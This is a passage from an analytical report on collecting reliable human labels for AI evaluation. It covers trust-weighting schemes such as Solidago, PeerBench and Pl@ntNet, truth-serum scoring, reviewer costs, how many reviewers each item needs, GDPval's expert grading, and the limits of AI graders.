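People use scales differently, so their scores need adjusting before anyone combines them. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, give an example of two people with identical preferences. One scores items 1, 2 and 3 at −3, −2 and 0, and the other scores items 2, 3 and 4 at 0, 4 and 6. Doubling the first person's scores and adding 4 gives −2, 0 and 4, which match the second person's scores on the two shared items, so the combined scores for items 1 to 4 are −2, 0, 4 and 6. Tournesol adjusts everyone else's scores to the scale of up to 100 of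 its most active trusted members.

Finally, Solidago combines the adjusted scores and converts the result to a scale from −100 to 100. It aims for roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the average, which favours videos that nearly everyone likes over videos that half of users love and half hate. (The formula as printed would give the 80th percentile, but Hoang and colleagues' explanation fits the 20th.)

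In this last step, one full vote can move a video's score by at most ten points. Two votes' worth of fake accounts could therefore lift a video that nobody else had compared to only about 20. Allouah and colleagues explain how such a cap works using a modified median, which is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + … + |z − xₙ|,

where x₁ to xₙ are the voters' scores and L is the most that one voter can change the result. Without the z² term, this would be the ordinary median. The extra term pulls the result towards zero unless enough people vote. If L is 0.1 and every voter gives an item a score of 1, the result is 0.1 with one voter, 0.5 with five, and 1 with ten or more. An ordinary mean or median has no such cap, so an item's only voter decides its score.

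If we code the five reviewers' votes as 1 and −1 and weight them equally, the modified median is −0.1. If C changed sides, the median would rise only to 0.1, but a developer who records any positive score as "agree" would get the opposite label. The cap is therefore more useful for developers who keep the score than for those who need a yes-or-no label.

### What Solidago guarantees

Solidago has two formal safeguards against manipulation. The first limits the effect of vouching, so that removing one member's vouches changes all users' trust scores by a combined total of at most four times that member's own trust. A fully trusted member who turned malicious could therefore create no more than four full members' worth of trust, however many fake accounts they vouched for. The second caps each vote's effect when Solidago combines the scores.

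Solidago scales and combines scores with a method adapted from Mehestan, which has a further guarantee. If all voters share the same preferences but use the scale differently, Mehestan recovers those preferences once enough people have voted on each item. Each pair of voters must also have scored at least two of the same items, and each voter must have given those items different scores. Allouah and colleagues suspect that no capped method can guarantee the same for preferences that only a majority shares, which would be a serious limit because real voters are rarely unanimous.

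Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users, some of whom scored videos the opposite way to everyone else. A tight cap made the scores more resistant to these users, while a looser one made them more accurate when most users were trustworthy. But in the simulation, every user who started with full trust was trustworthy, and untrustworthy users vouched for one another. The test therefore gives little evidence about what happens when a trusted member vouches for the wrong person.

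The evidence from the live site is that several active users liked the new system, which does not show that its scores are right. Tournesol also scores videos, not model outputs. AI developers could borrow the design, especially for open platforms where many items get only a few votes, but they would have to test it on their own labels.

### TrustGraph's grant reviewers

TrustGraph applied endorsement scores to a small panel of experts who evaluated grant applications. Hartnell and Battaglia report in *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2024) that it began with three trusted members and grew to 65. Members endorsed one another with a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent, and a PageRank-style calculation turned the endorsements into scores. Twelve people with no connections joined by submitting evidence of their work instead. The scores helped to decide who evaluated grants, how much influence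 they had and how much they earned.

The scores ran from 34 to 1,811, with a median of 76, so the top expert had as much trust as about 24 typical experts. If the other 64 had all scored 76 and votes were weighted by score, the effective panel size would have been about 12. Solidago prevents this kind of concentration by capping each person's trust at 1.

Hartnell and Battaglia conclude that the pilot was resistant to fake accounts and validated collective intelligence. Neither claim has much support, because they describe no attack on the system and do not compare its funding decisions with those of an unweighted vote. They also call the pilot "days-old", and Hartnell is affiliated with the project behind the software that calculated the scores. The pilot does show that a group can set up endorsement scores and use them to allocate real money.

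### Reviewers who agree with the consensus

Scores based on a reviewer's track record don't depend on who knows whom. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a benchmark in which at least three reviewers rate each test of AI models from −1 to 2. A test's final score for quality is the average of these ratings, weighted by the reviewers' reputations, and a reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final scores. Reviewers with high reputations get priority for new work, and those with persistently low ones may be removed.

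Trust scores based on agreement with the consensus should expose careless reviewers over time, since someone who rates at random will have a correlation near zero. But the scores also help to determine the consensus, so a group that is wrong can make itself appear reliable.

Suppose five reviewers with equal reputations rate four tests, and only one of them notices that the second test has a wrong answer key.

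| Test | Four reviewers | Dissenter | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 (wrong answer key) | 2 | −1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The four reviewers who missed the error each have a correlation of 0.97 with the final ratings, and the dissenter has 0.46. If these become their weights, the dissenter's share of the vote falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If another test has the same fault and everyone rates it as before, its final quality score is 1.7 instead of 1.4. The faulty test gets a higher score because the reviewer who was right has less influence.

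PeerBench also shows reviewers the ratings others have already given the same test. The dissenter could have kept a high reputation by copying those ratings, and would have had a financial reason to, because reviewers put down a deposit they can lose for systematically deviating from the consensus. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, instead hides all votes until voting closes. This prevents direct copying, but reviewers can still try to predict the majority, as they can in Community Notes.

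In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested weights of this kind on five small AI models that scored answers and summaries. After each item, a model's weight rose if its score was within half the scale's length of the consensus, and fell otherwise. One model was so poor that it tended to give lower scores to answers that were closer to the reference answers. But its scores were typically only about a fifth of the scale from the consensus, so its weight would usually have risen along with the others'.

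When Tian and colleagues had 80 per cent of the evaluators manipulate their scores, the trust weights gave almost the same results as a plain mean. For example, deliberately low scores cut the average reward for the models that wrote the answers by 52.2 per cent with trust weights and 52.1 per cent without. Without manipulation, taking the median of the five scores raised the correlation with the reference measure from 0.58 to 0.75. Tian and colleagues recognise the feedback loop and suggest adding occasional tasks with more reliable answers.

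### Trust scores for plant photographs

The closest test of trust scores on AI training data comes from Pl@ntNet, an app that identifies plants. Users upload photographs and vote on the species, and the resulting labels train the app's AI model. In *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024) explain that weighting users by how often they agree with others would undervalue botanists, because many species have few observations.

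Pl@ntNet instead counts how many different species a user has identified correctly, judging correctness by the current labels. Species that a user identifies only in other people's photographs count a tenth as much. If the total is n, the user's weight is

weight = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74.

A newcomer has a weight of 0.74, and someone who has identified 100 species has a weight of 8.2, enough to outvote eleven newcomers. Pl@ntNet updates the labels and weights in turn until they stop changing, as Dawid–Skene does. It counts successes and does not subtract failures, so a user who disagrees with the majority gains no credit for that species, but their weight does not directly fall.

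Lefort and colleagues compared the labels with the votes of 98 known experts on 26,811 observations. Pl@ntNet's method matched the experts on 99 per cent of observations, compared with 98 per cent for weighting by agreement and 97 per cent for majority vote. The difference was larger on the 1,263 observations where users disagreed. There, Pl@ntNet's labels retained almost 90 per cent of the species the experts had identified, while agreement weights retained 73 per cent and majority vote retained 71 per cent.

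These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the experts' own votes were counted. About 36 per cent of the test observations had no vote except the expert's, so majority vote could not have reached 97 per cent without the experts' votes. Experts also tend to have identified many species, so a method that gives more weight to people who have done so will favour their answers. A fairer test would remove the experts' votes and check whether the remaining users reached the same answer.

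The scores are still partly circular. Once users have identified eight species, their weight is above 2 and their vote alone can validate a label. They can then raise their weight further by uploading plants that nobody else checks. Lefort and colleagues found that the problem was worse when they treated the AI model as an ordinary user. Its weight grew until it outweighed the human voters, so the next model would have been trained mainly on the previous one's predictions. The researchers suggest giving the AI a fixed weight of 1.7, which is too low to validate a label alone.

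### Giving credit to a correct minority

Gold questions, which have known answers, are the simplest way to keep trust scores from just rewarding agreement with the majority, because a reviewer who answers them correctly gains influence even if most others disagree. They do not help with items whose answers nobody knows yet.

For some of those items, the developer can wait for later evidence. Prost proposes a system for scientific publishing in which reviewers stake some of their reputation on an assessment and gain or lose reputation only when slower evidence, such as citations, arrives. In Prost's simulations, the system rarely settled criticisms because the necessary evidence was seldom available. AI developers would often have the same difficulty, because they seldom find out what happened to a user.

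Other methods need no answer key at all. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Reviewers answer a question and also predict how many others will give each answer. They then earn

information score = ln(actual share who gave the answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore earns points for being more common than people expected, even if few people gave it.

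Suppose A and B know that the user's medicines could interact but expect most reviewers to overlook this, so they predict that 30 per cent will agree. C, D and E predict 20 per cent. The geometric mean is about 24 per cent, but 40 per cent agree. A and B each score ln(0.40/0.24), or about 0.5, while C, D and E each score about −0.2. A track-record score based on the majority label would have penalised A and B for the same votes.

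Prelec showed that answering honestly is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a very large group whose members would draw the same conclusions from the same information, so it does not cover a panel of five. Prost adds that the method assumes reviewers do not collude. A group could agree to give a rare answer and predict that almost nobody will give it.

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to choose the answer itself. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted and wins, even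 if most people say yes. Across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about 21 per cent fewer errors than majority vote.

The surprising-popularity rule fails when a mistaken minority is larger than people realise. If 10 per cent of reviewers believe a medical myth, but reviewers predict on average that only 5 per cent do, the myth becomes the label. On questions of value, a view does not become better because people underestimated its support. It would make more sense to use surprising popularity to choose which factual items to send to an expert than to set labels automatically.

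### Newcomers and fake accounts

Every trust score needs a starting point, which usually favours the people who joined first. Kamvar and colleagues propose trusting a network's designers and earliest users because they have less reason to destroy what they built. This suggests they are loyal, but not that they are accurate or representative. If a platform's founders are all software engineers who endorse their colleagues, engineers will have extra influence over every kind of item.

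Giving newcomers a normal weight is risky too, because if accounts are free, a reviewer with a bad record can open another one. Prost cites research showing that platforms with cheap accounts therefore have to distrust newcomers, which disadvantages the honest ones.

One way to reduce that cost is to record the strength of the evidence separately from the score. With r favourable and s unfavourable results, a method that Prost describes sets

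uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

A newcomer has an uncertainty of 1, while a reviewer with ten results of each kind has an uncertainty of 0.09. A single score could put both in the middle, even though the newcomer might be excellent and the veteran probably is not. The developer can test the newcomer with some gold questions. Reducing r and s a little each month also stops early members from relying on old successes.

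Developers who pay their reviewers can check identities directly, so fake accounts mainly threaten open platforms. A platform can make fake accounts less profitable by calculating several scores for each account and using the lowest, so that an attacker has to fake every score. In Prost's simulations, this pushed large networks of fake accounts down the rankings, but it also weakened the link between rank and quality for honest users.

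Platforms can also hold people responsible for their endorsements. In *RepuLink* (2026), a trust system in which members rate their dealings with one another, negative feedback about a member reduces the influence of those who endorsed them. Maria would then think harder before vouching for a stranger, or she might stop vouching for strangers, which would make it even harder for an honest newcomer to be heard.

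## What reliable labels cost

Gold questions, discussions and trust scores all take time, but the main cost of a label is usually the time that reviewers spend judging the item. The total is

cost = (items × reviewers per item × hours per judgement × hourly pay) + other costs,

where the other costs are recruitment, training, moderation and settling disputes.

Suppose the five reviewers each spend two minutes on a statement and earn $86 an hour. Their votes cost about $14 per statement, or $14,300 for 1,000 statements. If they split on 300 statements and a senior reviewer on the same pay spends ten minutes on each, that adds $4,300.

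### What reviewers earn

Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, says its average rate is $86 an hour. The Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor's job postings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and that the company paid out about $2 million a day. Less specialised work pays less, and Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the national average for AI trainers of all kinds at $31 an hour in early 2026.

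Developers pay more than reviewers receive. According to the investment-research company Sacra, contractors' pay accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of Mercor's revenue. An expert who earns $86 an hour would therefore cost a developer roughly $123 to $143 an hour.

### Public votes and citizens' assemblies

Votes on a platform like Polis are cheap because they are quick. The 38,252 votes in Collective Constitutional AI would take 91 hours at the median pace in Gelauff's data, about seven votes a minute, and would cost about $1,400 at $15 an hour. Moderation could easily cost more than the voting. A moderator paid $50 an hour who spent two minutes on each of the 1,127 statements participants submitted would cost about $1,900. The $100,000 grants in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme are a better guide to the cost of a whole project, which also needs staff, software and a way to recruit participants.

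A citizens' assembly, in which members of the public meet to discuss an issue before deciding, costs far more per person. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, say assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and often have room for only 100 to 200 people. A $300,000 assembly of 150 people, for example, would cost $2,000 per person.

The extra money pays for discussion, and for a process that the losing side may be more willing to accept. Fulay and colleagues tried to get some of these benefits more cheaply. An AI interviewer held 45-minute spoken interviews with over 90 people in two days, and other participants could then explore the interviews. In a randomised experiment, 181 people faced decisions they had opposed. Those who explored the interviews saw the decisions as more legitimate, but did not consistently become more willing to engage with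 people who disagreed with them. A developer doesn't need an assembly for most labels, but might need one for a few rules that will govern millions of conversations.

### How many reviewers an item needs

If r is the reliability of one reviewer and R is the reliability that the developer wants, rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of reviewers to average:

k = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)].

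For a target of 0.8, this is 4(1 − r)/r. The table applies it to reliabilities from earlier sections, rounding up.

| What reviewers judged | Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers for 0.8 | Reviewers for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words | 0.59 | 3 | 7 |
| HealthBench criteria | about 0.36 | 8 | 16 |
| Active listening (psychiatrists) | 0.30 | 10 | 21 |
| Boundaries (psychiatrists) | 0.09 | 41 | 91 |

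Raising the target reliability of the combined labels from 0.8 to 0.9 always multiplies the number of reviewers needed by 2.25, apart from rounding. Low reliability among individual reviewers is even more expensive. If a psychiatrist who charges $100 an hour spends five minutes on each of 360 replies, ten psychiatrists cost $30,000 and 41 cost $123,000.

Hiring 41 psychiatrists to rate boundaries would be a mistake, however. The formula assumes all reviewers measure the same thing and their errors cancel out. But Expert C wanted replies to remind users they were talking to an AI, and Expert A did not. An average of 41 ratings would be stable, but it would partly reflect how many of the 41 shared C's standard. Replacing the scale with two yes-or-no criteria would be cheaper and more informative.

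The formula fails when reviewers are evenly split between opposite rankings. Suppose half of them give a warm reply 5 and a cautious reply 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both replies will average about 3 no matter how many people rate them. Two reviewers picked at random are as likely to disagree completely as to agree perfectly, so r is zero and no number of reviewers is enough.

When people disagree on principle, the developer should estimate how many hold each view, and the precision of that estimate depends on sample size. Suppose 60 per cent of the public think a chatbot should not ask about other medicines. To get a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes an even split, a developer would typically need about 93 randomly chosen people. If each took two minutes and was paid $15 an hour, labelling that one statement would cost about $47. A 55–45 split would require about 380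 people.

### More items or more reviewers

With a budget of 1,000 ratings, a developer could have one person judge each of 1,000 items, five people judge each of 200, or twenty people judge each of 50. If the aim is to estimate an average, such as the share of a model's replies that pass, the uncertainty is

variance of the average = V(items)/N + V(within)/(N × K),

where N is the number of items, K is the number of reviewers per item, V(items) is the variation between items, and V(within) is the variation between reviewers judging the same item. N × K is 1,000 in all three designs, so the second term never changes. The first term shrinks as the number of items grows, so 1,000 × 1 is best.

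If the aim is to measure how opinion divides on each item, only K matters. The standard error of an item's share of yes votes is √[p(1 − p)/K], where p is the true share. The table assumes an average pass rate of 60 per cent, V(items) of 0.09 and V(within) of 0.15.

| Items × reviewers | Standard error of the average | Standard error for an item with a 60% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.5 points | 49 points |
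| 200 × 5 | 2.4 points | 22 points |
| 50 × 20 | 4.4 points | 11 points |

With one rating per item, the developer cannot tell whether people disagree. If 600 of 1,000 ratings are yes, people might all agree that 600 replies are good and 400 are bad, or they might split 60 to 40 on every reply.

### The Google study

Researchers from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology investigated this choice for tests that compare two AI models. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used four sources of human ratings:

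- 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated for toxicity
- 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety
- 4,554 texts that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness
- 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five raters each (the study used two of the three questions they answered)

They then simulated new ratings. For each item, the simulator drew the probability of every answer from a distribution fitted to the real data. It used these probabilities to generate answers from K human reviewers and K answers from model A, so A imitated people perfectly. Model B's answers came from the same probabilities mixed with random noise. The researchers scored both models against the simulated people and repeated this 1,000 times to see whether A's lead was larger than chance would explain. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 reviewers per item.

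The best design depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy measures whether the model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. Total variation compares the full spread of the model's answers with that of people's answers. If 60 per cent of people call a comment toxic and 90 per cent of a model's answers do, the model is accurate on that comment, but its total variation is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

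The table shows the smallest budget that separated the models when B had 30 per cent noise, and the number of reviewers per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: reviewers per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: reviewers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
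| Offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks*, a March 2026 summary by Korn and Welty, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. It also concludes that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them well.

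The advice about more than ten reviewers applies to developers who care about the spread of opinion. For accuracy, one or two reviewers per item worked best on four of the five sets of ratings. The large numbers in the table for total variation gave the lowest p-value, but fewer reviewers might also have been enough. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best number of reviewers was between one and eight.

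On a budget of 1,000 ratings, a test with 140 reviewers per item would contain only seven texts, which is too few for a real test. The design works in the simulation because model B has the same amount of noise mixed into every item. A real model might handle open insults well and sarcasm badly, and seven texts could easily miss that. The researchers did not collect new ratings to check their results, which they say was beyond their budget.

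The simulation also treated every rating as if it came from a different person, but in practice one harsh reviewer may rate dozens of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by resampling real ratings. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Keeping these batches together raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

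One suggestion is to have more people rate each item. But even with batches, one reviewer per item was best for accuracy on the toxicity data, so the total number of reviewers may matter more than the number per item. If reviewers varied in strictness as much as HealthBench's physicians did, having only 20 people do all the ratings in the 1,000 × 1 design (1,000 items, one rating each) would raise the standard error of the average from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

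### GDPval

GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, shows how expensive expert grading can become. OpenAI built it from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a sales forecast (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which would take a professional almost seven hours each on average.

Recruitment and checking were expensive before any grading began. Experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and had 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and about 90 per cent of applicants were rejected. OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour, including for training. Each task received five human reviews on average.

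Experts in the relevant occupation graded the models. They read the request and its reference files, then compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

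A comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues separately estimate that an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. (The match with Mercor's hourly rate is a coincidence.) At $86 each, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000, and grading all seven models would cost about $1.2 million. The true cost may be lower, because experts who had already graded a task probably needed less time to grade it again. At one hour per comparison, it would be about $94,000 per model. The cost could also be higher, because people with 14 years' experience usually earn more than the median wage.

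With tasks this expensive, it can make sense to use several reviewers per item even if the developer only wants an average. The number of reviewers that gives the most precise average for the money is

K = √[(cost of an item / cost of a judgement) × V(within)/V(items)].

The professional's own work on a GDPval task cost about $361 at median wages. With that as the cost of an item, $86 as the cost of a judgement, and the same variances as before, K is about 2.6. Three experts per attempt was therefore a reasonable choice, although GDPval's three attempts per task make its design more complicated than the formula assumes.

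Even after all this checking, agreement between experts averaged only 70.8 per cent. A preference for the model scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human 0, and agreement was 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance, partly because they thought measures such as Krippendorff's alpha were less suitable for ordered scores. This is not a strong reason, because alpha has a version for ordered scores.

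OpenAI also asked other experts to review some of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They rated about 3 per cent of it catastrophic, meaning that using it could do serious harm. But they judged 23 per cent of it better than the professional's work, so those losses might have been wins with a different grader.

### Automated graders as substitutes

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to build an automated grader for GDPval. It reads the request, the files, the two pieces of work being compared and a rubric written by experts, then picks the better piece. It agreed with the experts 65.7 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another.

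If chance agreement is about 50 per cent, the experts' agreement was 20.8 points above chance and the grader's was 15.7 points above, about a quarter less. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't handle them, for example when they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main method.

The grader's errors may also favour particular models. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another when it graded models from companies other than OpenAI, and was lower for capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that AI models often rate their own outputs above others. A developer comparing its own model with a competitor's should therefore not rely on a grader from its own model's family.

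An overall agreement figure can also hide poor performance on close comparisons. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that a grader's agreement with people fell when the test included only the best systems, and rose when it included very different ones. Automated graders are therefore least dependable for comparing good systems with each other, which is mostly what developers want to do.

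The case for replacing non-expert reviewers with AI models is stronger. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), tested five methods of grading one answer at a time, using five AI models and four benchmarks that experts had graded. Giving the model a single rubric worked best, reducing error by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the time and cost.

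Breaking the rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results. Splitting a vague scale into narrower questions, as suggested above for the psychiatrists, may help people to agree but make an AI grader less accurate, so developers should test each version with the graders they plan to use.

AI graders are also poor substitutes for a crowd when the developer wants the spread of opinion. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 AI models judge how short texts relate to each other, using three datasets with many human labels per item. They measured the squared error between the models' vote shares and people's, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would produce the same error:

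equivalent number of people = expected error of one person / error of the AI panel.

On an item that divides people 60 to 40, one person's expected error is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. A panel with an error of 0.16 would therefore be worth three people. Across the three datasets, the panel of 32 models was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people per item. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models share many errors. Choosing more varied models and weighting them can help, but a developer who needs the views of 20 people should still survey that many.

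A developer can check an AI grader against existing human labels before using it to replace human reviewers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for datasets where different people labelled different items. In its simulations, AI graders that were noisier than people passed less than 5 per cent of the time. It recommends using more items when each has only a few human labels or when there are only two possible answers.

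### Saving experts for the hard items

A mixed design uses experts only where they add the most value. They write the grading standards, several AI models apply them to every item, and the experts judge the items the models disagree on.

If three experts each judge 10,000 items, at five minutes per judgement and $86 an hour, their time costs a developer $215,000. If the experts judge only the 2,000 items on which AI models disagree, it costs $43,000. The saving may be smaller than this, because experts also tend to disagree about texts that divide AI models, so these items may need more than three experts each.

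*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI handles the first part of this process. Senior experts explain how they would judge real AI outputs, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts apply the standards independently, a senior expert settles disagreements, and the company adjusts an AI grader until it reproduces the resulting labels. The work took several hundred hours of interviews across all the subjects the company covers. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would cost $45,000, but the cost per item falls as the developer reuses the grader.

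Forum AI tested the method on replies about the news. Two experts had an alpha of 0.83 on what type of source a reply cited, 0.72 on whether the reply was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way it leaned, which was just below the company's own minimum of 0.67. The grader's F1 scores against the final labels on the same three questions were 0.81, 0.86 and 0.79.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their grader with two AI agents that had to invent their own rubrics for source quality. On identifying bad sources, kappa with the experts was 0.79 for the calibrated grader and 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. But the agents had not seen the experts' standards or labels, and "bad" meant whatever those standards counted as bad, such as commercial content. The result shows that an AI model cannot guess a company's definition, but not how much of the improvement required the interviews. A short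 written definition might have achieved much of it.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a project that sorted tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Two experts had spent six months improving the labelling instructions. The researchers started again from the earliest version. They had six AI models label 6,595 new remarks, then selected 120 on which the models disagreed. Each expert labelled 60 of these and gave reasons, and an AI model used their answers to revise the instructions. The researchers compared this method with two other ways of using the experts' time.

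| How experts improved the instructions | Time per expert | Accuracy of AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version, no further work | None | 53.4% |
| Six months of labelling and discussion | Six months, part-time | 57.8% |
| Checking changes proposed by an AI model | 0.9 hours | 53.7% at best |
| Answering questions about disagreements | 3.0 hours | 60.5% at best |
| Labelling disputed remarks and giving reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |

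At $86 an hour, the best method used about $480 of expert time. One expert labelling all 6,595 remarks at the same speed would take about 310 hours and cost about $27,000. But the AI labels were wrong about a third of the time, so the two options do not produce labels of the same quality.

The claim by He and colleagues that their method shortens months of work to days is too optimistic, because the two experts had already spent six months on the project and learned how to resolve difficult cases. They also labelled the disputed remarks only after trying the other two methods. The study is good evidence that experts' time is better spent on disputed items than on approving an AI model's suggestions, but experts new to a project might need much longer than three hours.

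Like a panel that discusses only its disputed items, this design misses mistakes that all the models share, so the experts should also see a random sample of the agreed items. If 5 per cent of the labels on the 8,000 agreed items in the earlier example are wrong, the dataset contains 400 of these errors. Having three experts judge 200 of the agreed items would cost $4,300 and find about ten errors on average. A sample of this size is enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

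A single final label can also hide disagreement among experts. When Forum AI's experts disagree deeply, which the company calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that this discards meaningful ambiguity and that another panel might have set different standards. They plan to mark contested items, which would cost little because the company already collects the separate judgements.

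Agreement between AI models is a poor reason to skip human reviewers on questions of value. All six models might answer that a chatbot should ask about other medicines while 60 per cent of the public think it should not. A developer would discover this disagreement only by asking the public. Asking 93 people costs $47, so a developer can afford to ask about the most important statements.
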